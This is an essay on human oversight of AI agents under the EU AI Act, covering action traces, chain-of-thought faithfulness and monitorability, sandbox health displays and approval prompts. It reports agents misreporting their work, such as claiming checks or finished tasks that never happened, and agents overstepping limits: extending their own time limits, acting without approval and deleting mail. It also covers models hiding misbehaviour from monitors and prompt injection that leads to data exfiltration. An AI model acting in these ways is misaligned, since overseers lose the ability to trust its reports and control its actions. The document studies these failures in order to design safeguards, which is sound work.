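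The contents list that DIN published suggests a much more concrete document than Article 14. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It includes clauses on reaction times and overload, and functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing output and for reaching a safe state. A separate section covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with a clause headed "Limitations on residual risk". That could make it harder for providers to substitute instructions in the manual for engineered measures.

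Another clause concerns testing for automation bias. Testing could matter a lot because a provider can fail a test, whereas almost any warning message arguably keeps a recruiter "aware" of the bias. However, the test would need a pass mark, so somebody would have to decide how many planted errors a recruiter should catch.

The part on biometric identification includes a clause under which the software should technically block any match that nobody has reviewed. This is the sequence that the interface proposal predicts, and it probably works here because Article 14 is unusually specific about biometrics. A programmer can make the software wait for two confirmations, but can't write a check for whether oversight was "effective".

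The timetable leaves little room to adapt the standard to agents. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up delayed AI standards by skipping the final formal vote when the public enquiry has a positive outcome, and addressing comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, problems with agents raised in the enquiry won't be addressed until the second edition.

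The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 42105 also offers guidance on human oversight. Nannini and colleagues object that it assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. That assumption fits a program that scores one CV at a time, but not an agent that has a second agent check references while a third arranges the interviews.

### Can an overseer do what the law expects?

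Gardhouse and colleagues think that Article 14 requires a kind of control that agents rarely allow. It assumes that a person can follow the agent's behaviour as it happens and that someone can halt or reverse its actions, but agents may act too quickly for that, or in ways that nobody can undo. Providers of agents also depend on the companies that train the underlying models for information about how those models behave, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure duties too limited to ensure that providers get it.

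This objection is strong where many agents interact at high speed. It is weaker for the recruitment agent, because rejections don't need to go out within seconds and the scaffold can make the agent wait. Waiting costs money, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that close oversight undermines the reason for buying an agent. But the duty falls on the provider, so one possible answer is that a hiring agent nobody can oversee should not be sold. The drafters may intend a more lenient rule, since the standard includes a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

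Nannini and colleagues raise a different problem, that the agent itself may evade oversight. A language model learns from text that contains many examples of people and organisations avoiding scrutiny. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, may also have rewarded it for getting around human or automated checks. Because telling the model to accept oversight is not enough in either case, they conclude that oversight needs constraints outside the model.

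The recruitment agent's stop button should therefore cut off the scaffold's access to the email system instead of sending the model a message asking it to stop. Displays also need to get their information from a source outside the model. Nannini and colleagues cite a test of deployed agents in which some reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed were unfinished.

This is the best argument that Article 14 covers more than what appears on the screen, because it derives a requirement for the scaffold from a duty to make human oversight effective. It remains an interpretation that no court has tested. Nannini and colleagues also find much of what they want in Article 15, which separately requires cybersecurity. They read it as requiring limits on an agent's permissions that the model cannot override. For example, an agent that summarises emails should be technically unable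 to send or delete them. As in the trading and payment rules, some of the most important safeguards come from a technical duty separate from the duty of human oversight.

The overseer may also become a substitute for these safeguards. Nannini and colleagues discuss an analysis of Article 14 by the legal scholar Fink, who worries that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. On this view, more intensive oversight may accompany weaker safeguards elsewhere, because a company that can point to a human reviewer has less reason to fix the agent.

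This could happen in recruitment. Suppose the agent systematically marks down applicants with employment gaps, and a recruiter approves 300 of its rankings in a day. When an applicant complains, the company can produce a log with the recruiter's name beside every approval. If the interface also recorded in detail what she saw and clicked, the company's case against her would look stronger.

The Act offers some protection. Oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, so hiring a reviewer does not excuse a provider from making the agent accurate and secure. Under Article 26(2), the company may rely only on overseers who have training, authority and support. But Fink's worry is as much about incentives as legal duties, and a reviewer may well be cheaper than a redesign. An interface rule could make this problem worse if it adds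 a prompt or a log regardless of whether the overseer has the time and information to use it.

### Steering agents before 2027

Regulators may be able to act before the high-risk duties apply. *Chilling autonomy* (Cihon, 2024) argues that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give policymakers tools to steer developers towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight.

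This approach is attractive because liability and consumer law are not limited to the AI Act's list of eight areas, so they could also cover the accounts agent. If a software firm advertises a stop button that does not stop payments, a consumer authority or a customer's lawyer might call the advertisement misleading without needing a special rule about agents. In the earlier inequality, existing law can raise L, the firm's loss when somebody exposes a fake.

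General law does less to increase p, the chance of exposure, because lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong. It also doesn't specify what an engineer should build. A firm that fears liability might add a real stop control, but it might also add a contract clause making the customer responsible for every payment. An interface rule can at least specify the control in advance.

Official guidance can fill in some of the detail that the law leaves out, though with less force. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on human oversight under the AI Act that treats enabling a human-machine interface as a separate measure, alongside measures for design and development.

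The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies at the model level. A company that follows it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's rules for such models. The code covers loss of control and lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues find almost nothing in it about how to oversee an agent, except a brief reference to transparency into the model's reasoning. It does not discuss model-level emergency stops.

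Work on infrastructure is at an earlier stage. Nannini and colleagues report that the US standards institute NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, after a non-binding request for public input on topics that included identity management for agents. A standard for agent identities would help with the display discussed earlier, which shows which agent made a payment and on whose authority, but the AI Act's oversight article does not require anyone to create such a standard.

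## Showing users what an agent does, why, and where it runs

Many developers already show users what their agent is doing as it works. The accounts agent's screen might have a list of steps, a panel of reasoning that the clerk can open, and a label showing that the agent runs in a sandbox. A law could require any of these, but developers would have to do very different work to provide each one. Ordinary software can produce the list of steps, while the reasoning has to come from the model, so a developer who wants it to look better has to change the model. Few products display anything about the sandbox's condition.

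### Who writes the trace

Either the model or the scaffold can produce an action trace. The model does it by writing a sentence of commentary at each step, and the scaffold does it by saving a line whenever it carries out a tool call. Suppose the agent has just paid the fraudster's invoice, and the clerk wants to see what happened:

| Written by the agent | Recorded by the scaffold |
|---|---|
| Opened the packaging supplier's invoice. | 09:14:02 Opened invoice_0881.pdf |
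| Matched it to the purchase order. | 09:14:05 Searched purchase orders: one match, £4,200 |
| Confirmed the supplier's bank details. | (no entry) |
| Paid the supplier £4,200. | 09:14:11 Sent payment request: £4,200, account ending 7731. Bank's reply: accepted |

The agent never looked up the bank details. It copied the account number from the invoice and then wrote that it had checked the details, as a bookkeeper's report usually says at this point. The model doesn't need a motive to write this, since it learned to produce likely text and the sentence is likely. The scaffold logs a lookup only when it runs one, so its record shows no lookup. That missing entry is the most useful information on the screen, but it can't be seen in the agent's own account.

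A rule that required only a step-by-step account would allow the left-hand column. If the rule accepted only the scaffold's records, the developer would have to send all of the agent's actions through a part of the scaffold that records them, and build the display from those records. This would take little work for most agents, because the scaffold already handles the calls.

The scaffold's record can still mislead, because it contains what the agent requested and what came back, which may differ from what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant whose agent was ordering pizza and side dishes. The trace listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. A scaffold that accurately recorded three clicks on "add to cart" would have given the same wrong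 impression. To catch the error, it would have had to read the cart afterwards. Similarly, a bank's "accepted" may mean only that the payment is queued, so the screen shouldn't show "Paid" until the scaffold has checked the account.

Agents that operate websites with a mouse and keyboard are harder to trace. The scaffold may record "click at 412, 633", which is accurate but doesn't tell a clerk what the agent did. The record has to be translated into "pressed Confirm payment", and if a model does the translating, the clerk must again trust a model. A developer can put a screenshot beside each translated step, or have the agent call the bank's software directly so that the record contains a named action and an amount. A strict rule about traces would favour the second approach, which is probably a good side effect, although many websites don't let agents call their software directly.

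### How much to show

An accurate trace can still be too long to use. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered a quiz question about which two American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Many people could answer the question themselves in less time.

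Showing only the result has the opposite problem, because it can hide a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the figures fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed a check of its output. Similarly, the accounts agent could pay the right amount to the right supplier without opening the purchase order.

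Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that the display should emphasise cues that help someone recognise a failure in time to act. A researcher in the laboratory used a plot of a fly's left and right front legs as such a cue. A walking fly alternates its front legs, so if the two lines rose together, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. For the clerk, the warning about a changed account number would be another.

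This works only if somebody anticipates the error. The same researcher described a fault that shifted every label by one video frame, but the plot still looked fine.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies to test several answers to the question of how much detail to show users. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser while the screen shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

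In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once, as busy people might. Excluding runs that ended in timeouts or technical faults, the person and the agent together got a food order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna appetisers in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Most participants found the trace verbose or repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

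The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family buying aquarium tickets did not live in Washington State. Participants judged finished answers, two out of three of which were wrong. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Judging an answer took almost nine minutes with the specification and six and a half with the others. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

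Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This helps explain why the flowchart did badly. Agents usually have sensible plans, and a flowchart displays the plan prominently but makes mistakes in individual steps hard to see.

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace, so clicking a requirement brought up the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

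| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. The four-point difference is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the new one's small advantage came from two fewer rejections of correct answers. With only twelve participants, the speed improvement could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

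Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements made people overconfident. The researchers added the marks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so even a false claim to have met a requirement got a green mark that made it look official.

Check marks based on the scaffold's own tests might work better, although these studies did not include them. Ordinary software can test whether a bank account matches the company's records, but not whether the agent consulted enough sources, which several participants wanted to know.

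Every interface in the last study, including the one that made people more confident in wrong answers, would satisfy a rule requiring a visible action trace. Regulators could instead require developers to test whether users find planted errors. These hour-long sessions did not measure how well people keep checking over weeks and months.

### Whether the reasoning is real

The scaffold's record shows that the agent paid a new account, but not why. The agent may have misread a digit or obeyed the fraudster's hidden instruction, and the software firm would fix these faults differently. Many products therefore also display some of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts.

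This text is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the model's behaviour. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the idea with a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. When reasoning is faithful, the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning:

P → C → A

When the written reasoning is unfaithful, some of the prompt's influence on the answer bypasses it, and the reasoning may be a plausible account produced alongside the answer. The paper proposes testing whether the reasoning is sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer) and necessary (changing it would change the answer).

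For the accounts agent, P includes the invoice with its hidden text, and A is the payment request. If the hidden text caused the agent to choose the new account, but the agent's reasoning mentions only that the invoice matches the purchase order, the reasoning is incomplete. It omits the hidden text's influence, which the clerk needed to know about.

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers often plant a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases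 where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Young also reports that three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. If a law required "80% faithful" reasoning, whether a model complied would therefore depend partly on the classifier used.

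Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and may justify each answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models also sometimes make a mistake in their written steps and correct it without mentioning the correction. A clerk might then see a wrong tax calculation above the right payment and raise a false alarm.

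The reasoning can still be useful despite these results. A model can follow a hint without thinking about it, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) made the bad behaviour difficult enough that the models had to work it out in writing. The models then exposed what they were doing, and they learned to hide it only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by humans. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also examines how a task's difficulty affects whether a model relies on its written reasoning, by inserting errors into the text and observing what follows.

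Displayed reasoning should therefore be better at revealing an elaborate scheme than a careless slip. Paying an invoice is easy, and a capable model may hardly need to reason about it, so the clerk may have little reasoning to check.

### GPT-6 Astra

The range of tasks a model can do without written reasoning is also growing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour, compared with earlier models.

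In the tests, a second AI model acted as a monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it generally did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and left out the evidence the monitor needed. In one coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol was more explicit about bypassing the rule.

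When the monitor saw only actions and final answers, it did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this was real progress, because in certain tests Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But the improvement in one test wasn't progress, because both models secretly passed on confidential figures and Astra scored better by hiding them less skilfully.

Regulators may need only the record of an agent's actions to catch highly destructive ones, and OpenAI expects a monitor to flag many of these without seeing the agent's reasoning. But it is hard to tell from actions alone whether an agent failed honestly or was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. It is similarly hard, on a smaller scale, to tell whether a bad payment was an honest mistake.

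OpenAI also measured how well a model can control its reasoning when instructed to, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

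OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) includes some reassuring details. The findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI was testing its own product, which makes the unfavourable results more credible because it had nothing to gain from inventing them.

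### Why a duty to show reasoning could backfire

If a law required the accounts agent to display its raw reasoning, the clerk might read that a supplier "is probably a scam" or that "nobody will check this one". The software firm would get complaints, and so would the laboratory that trained the model. The laboratory could respond by penalizing the model in training for reasoning that looks bad.

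The reward in this kind of training depends on the written reasoning, so the model earns the same reward whether it stops considering if anyone will check the payment or merely stops writing about it. In the second case, the display looks better but the behaviour stays the same, and investigators lose evidence they used to have. Astra's ability to write about a desk while answering a history question suggests that some models have enough control over their reasoning to do this.

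OpenAI raised a version of this problem when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it explained that monitoring a chain of thought requires the model to express its thoughts unaltered, so it did not want to train the reasoning to comply with its policies or please users. It also did not want to show users the unfiltered reasoning, so it displayed a summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. The competitive concern is presumably that rivals could train their own models on the full text. A summary is also easier to read, which matters given how participants reacted to long traces.

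The argument for privacy has a weakness. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it, yet the model's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. Keeping the reasoning from users evidently did not preserve its value as evidence. A duty to display it would add another pressure to the existing one, which OpenAI has not yet explained.

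A user who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning cannot check it against the original, and the summary may leave out the hidden instruction. Young's results suggest how much of a model's reasoning can be missing from what it tells the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the visible answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same dataset and finds that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of the cases where the hint had worked, with individual models ranging from 19.6% to 94.7%. These were answers rather than summaries, and a separate model instructed to summarise might do much better, but checking that would require the original text.

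This suggests giving the raw reasoning to people other than users, such as investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and outside researchers later investigated. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one investigation, wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined" it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* The transcripts were valuable even though customers had never seen them.

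A regulator could let developers show users a labelled summary of an agent's reasoning and require them to keep the original for authorised evaluators. The evaluators would compare samples of the two and report how often the summaries omitted something important. Developers would also have to disclose whether they had graded the reasoning during training. They would still feel some pressure to tidy it up, knowing that evaluators would read it, but the regulator could tell evaluators not to penalise reasoning for being ugly.

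An interface can show users a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the architecture do not account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. Such a standard would apply to the model itself. An interface rule could not replace it, because a developer whose model writes no reasoning could truthfully show users an empty panel.

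### The condition of the sandbox

The accounts agent needs a sandbox if it can write and run its own programs, for instance to extract figures from invoices in unusual formats. A faulty program could delete the company's files or send them to a stranger, so the software firm gives the sandbox its own files and few network connections.

Many products with this kind of agent already show that it is working in a sandbox. Feng and colleagues suggest that a health display could also show the sandbox's age and any evidence of leakage. Age matters because a sandbox that has run for weeks may contain old invoices, forgotten passwords and software that the agent installed. Evidence of leakage might be a connection to an unapproved address or a change to a file outside the sandbox.

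To display this truthfully, the software firm would have to build something like the following:

- a gateway that carries all of the sandbox's network traffic and records every attempted connection
- a monitor on the host computer that detects changes to files the sandbox should not reach
- decoy passwords inside the sandbox with no legitimate use, so that any attempt to log in with one raises an alarm
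- a record of when the firm last wiped and rebuilt the sandbox

The firm has to keep the monitoring and the records out of the agent's reach. Passi and Singh describe a test that Sakana AI, a software company, ran on an agent called The AI Scientist. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend it. An agent with that kind of access might also be able to change its own health report.

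A firm has to look for leakage to report on it honestly, so a duty to report would lead firms to do monitoring that few users would know to ask for. Deciding what they should report is difficult, because "no leakage detected" is true of both a secure sandbox and a leaking one with a poor monitor.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 sandboxes is leaking and the monitor detects 30% of leaks without ever raising a false alarm. Among the sandboxes with a green light, the proportion that are leaking is:

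(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.70) ≈ 0.7%

The green light has reduced the risk from 1% to 0.7%. A clerk would probably take the light to mean the risk was close to zero, and might let the agent handle more sensitive files. The display could then do more harm than a blank space.

A sandbox's age is easier to measure but also easy to manipulate. A firm could reset it by restarting the sandbox every night, without deleting anything inside. A new sandbox with an open network connection is more dangerous than an old one without a connection. Neither measure covers the routes that the agent has permission to use. An agent allowed to send email can send out the supplier list without breaking the sandbox.

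It's also unclear what a clerk should do about an amber light. The scaffold could stop the agent automatically and alert the software firm's security staff, who can at least investigate. OpenAI took this approach after the Hugging Face breach. Its monitoring of internal use of Astra alerts people who can stop the work, and OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new safeguards. The clerk might only need to see that the agent had stopped and whether any payments had gone out.

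A firm could test the monitoring by staging harmless escapes. A tester could make a copy of the sandbox that contains only invented invoices, then run programs that try to send them to an address the tester controls. This would measure how many known escape routes the monitor detects, but not whether it would detect one that only a very capable agent could find. The screen could show the date and result of the last test, such as 18 of 20 escapes detected, instead of a green light.

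## Approval prompts, standing rules and supervised operation

An approval prompt lets a clerk refuse an agent's bad payment before it is made, whereas an action trace usually shows it to her after the money has gone. Many agents already have approval prompts, so a law that only required one would change little. It would have more effect if it also covered which actions need approval, what the prompt must show, and whether the agent then does exactly what the clerk approved.

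### From proposal to payment

In a well-built accounts agent, the £4,200 payment to the packaging supplier goes through five steps:

1. The model proposes the payment by writing a tool call with the payee, account number and amount.
2. The scaffold classifies the action, in this case as spending money.
3. The scaffold looks for a standing rule that covers the action. If no rule allows or refuses it outright, the scaffold shows the clerk a prompt.
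4. The clerk allows or refuses the payment.
5. The scaffold sends the request to the bank, or tells the model that the clerk refused.

The model takes part only in the first step. Instructing it to ask before it pays anyone is no safer than writing spending limits into its instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. If a law prohibits payments without approval, the firm has to hold each request in the scaffold until it is approved, regardless of what the model writes.

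*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions. It examines how users state a permission, how the system turns it into an internal policy, and how the system enforces that policy. Twelve systems enforce at least some policies with ordinary code or by asking the user. Others leave the judgement to an AI model, which an attacker may be able to fool. None of the 21 comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

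For the second step, the firm must decide which actions are consequential. This is easy for the accounts agent, which might have a dozen tools, because an engineer can label the payment tool by hand. A general assistant may connect to hundreds of tools from different companies, and their technical names mean little to its user. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and has a language model label each tool from its name, description and input format.

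Yan tested this classifier on 100 tools held out of its development. It chose exactly the same action labels as human annotators for 69.0% of them, and the same main action for 90.0%. Yan then simulated a user who had prohibited one kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the prohibited tools and stopped 4% of the others. When the program referred uncertain cases to the user, the share of prohibited tools that could pass without review fell to 11%, but needless prompts rose to 7%.

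Yan chose many ambiguous tools on purpose, so a typical set might be easier to classify. But none had the kind of deceptive description an attacker would write. The classifier also labels each tool rather than each use of it, so a £4 payment and a £4 million payment made with the same tool get the same label. Yan considers the classifier too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

The step between approval and execution also needs engineering, because an approval can go out of date. Suppose the clerk approves the payment at 10:00, a colleague blocks the supplier at 10:05 after a call from the police, and the agent sends the request at 10:10. By then, the clerk's approval is out of date. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Beyond Approved Actions*. They built a system called EffectMatch that ties an approval to the approved changes, the current state of the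 records and a single use. If someone blocks the supplier, the approval lapses, much as a European payment code stops working when the payee changes. If the agent sends the request twice, the second attempt fails because the first used up the approval.

EffectMatch also compares an action's effects with what somebody approved. For example, marking an invoice as paid could trigger an automatic notification that nobody had agreed to send. Before finalizing any database changes, EffectMatch checks them against the approved list and undoes them all if anything differs. On 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct change and blocked every incorrect one that Zhang and colleagues tried. The researchers chose the faults, and the systems were set up so that EffectMatch could observe the relevant changes.

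EffectMatch can do less once a payment has reached an outside bank. If the bank's reply goes missing, EffectMatch can only stop the agent from retrying or moving on until someone finds out what happened.

A firm can satisfy a rule that the agent must ask for approval with a dialog box, but a rule that the agent may do only what somebody approved requires most of the mechanisms described above. The stricter rule also determines who may write the list of approved actions. If the agent describes its own action and the scaffold checks the result against that description, the agent is approving its own action.

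### How often people say yes

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them at least sometimes prompted the user to decide on individual actions. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest. It prompted the user about every action a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

The fifth was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent used it to open Gmail, an action that would have required permission in chat mode. A law about approval prompts would have to cover every route to an action. Otherwise, a firm could comply in the chat window while its agent took the same action through the browser without approval.

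Some controls were also misleading. Claude offers the settings "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical record marked the request as needing no approval. When asked, Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's message. Michael and Roesner could not see inside any of the products, and the products change quickly. However, a regulator could find this kind of fault with an ordinary account.

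When agents ask for permission, people nearly always agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

This approval rate doesn't by itself show that users review carelessly, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic contrasts the rate with the 39% of Claude Code's plans that users reject, but a programmer may reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different design.

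Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused the command, and testers refused less often later in a session than at the start. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

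The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it says customers who use automated review finish more work. Even so, a firm could comply with a law requiring approval prompts by using prompts like these, which most testers approved when they should not have.

Many users stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

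### A permitted step in a forbidden workflow

Even a careful reviewer can approve the wrong thing if the prompt shows only the next action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

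Nothing in the prompt is suspicious, because the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The user's restriction is at the start of the conversation and the copying happened several steps ago, so the clerk would have to connect the two herself.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make that connection for her. Behind it, a monitor records every tool call and keeps track of what each file came from. Write L(z) for the ancestry of a file z, meaning the data it descends from. When the agent makes a new file z′ out of inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor carries over the ancestry of them all:

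L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Renaming or copying report.csv therefore doesn't remove the raw rows from its ancestry. A genuine summary also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor must also check how the agent derived the file. It then classifies the proposed action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if its evidence is incomplete.

The screen shows the clerk her original restriction in her own words, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It leaves out the verdict. She can open the two events that support the statement and decide for herself.

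To test the design, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them malicious, making 960 decisions in total. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
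| Same facts, with evidence linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The linked screen contained the same facts as the full log, so comparing the two shows the effect of organising those facts. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked screen, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so linking might make no difference. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, of which people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

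The volunteers who saw a short description still refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of the requests in this study were malicious, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The clerk's work is much more like Anthropic's test. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently. Each screen had only 20 users, all unpaid and recruited through social media, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

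The volunteers also saw only correct statements about consequences. If the monitor misses a violation, the clerk could trust its reassuring summary and approve something she would have questioned in a plain log.

Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor separately. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. They then used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns without asking anyone, and compared this with approving everything:

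| | Unsafe actions carried out (of 120 runs) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, everything approved | 52 | 104 |
| First agent, with the gate | 6 | 100 |
| Second agent, everything approved | 58 | 110 |
| Second agent, with the gate | 7 | 106 |

When the researchers removed the monitor's memory of earlier steps, it caught 16 of the 80 violations that depended on those steps, down from 69. What the screen shows about an attachment therefore depends on the underlying software, as the interface proposal predicts.

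Attacks adapted to evade the monitor reduced its detection of multi-step violations from 86.2% to 75.0%. When some records were missing, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%, because the gate blocked whatever it could not classify. Both agents ran on small models, which may be easier to mislead than the models firms sell.

The accounts agent's £1,000 threshold has the same weakness as a prompt about report.csv. If the clerk refuses the £4,200 payment, the agent could propose five payments of £840 to the same supplier, and each would go through without a prompt. The scaffold could prevent this by adding up payments to each supplier, but it also needs a record of what the clerk meant by refusing. A prompt with only "Allow" and "Deny" doesn't record whether the clerk was refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues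 (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their permission decisions. They recommend letting people make this distinction.

### Letting a model review the actions

Anthropic has moved away from asking users for approval. In August 2026 it made automated review, called auto mode, the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans. It argues that people click through prompts or switch them off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and the safer alternative, a sandbox, needs new configuration for each new capability.

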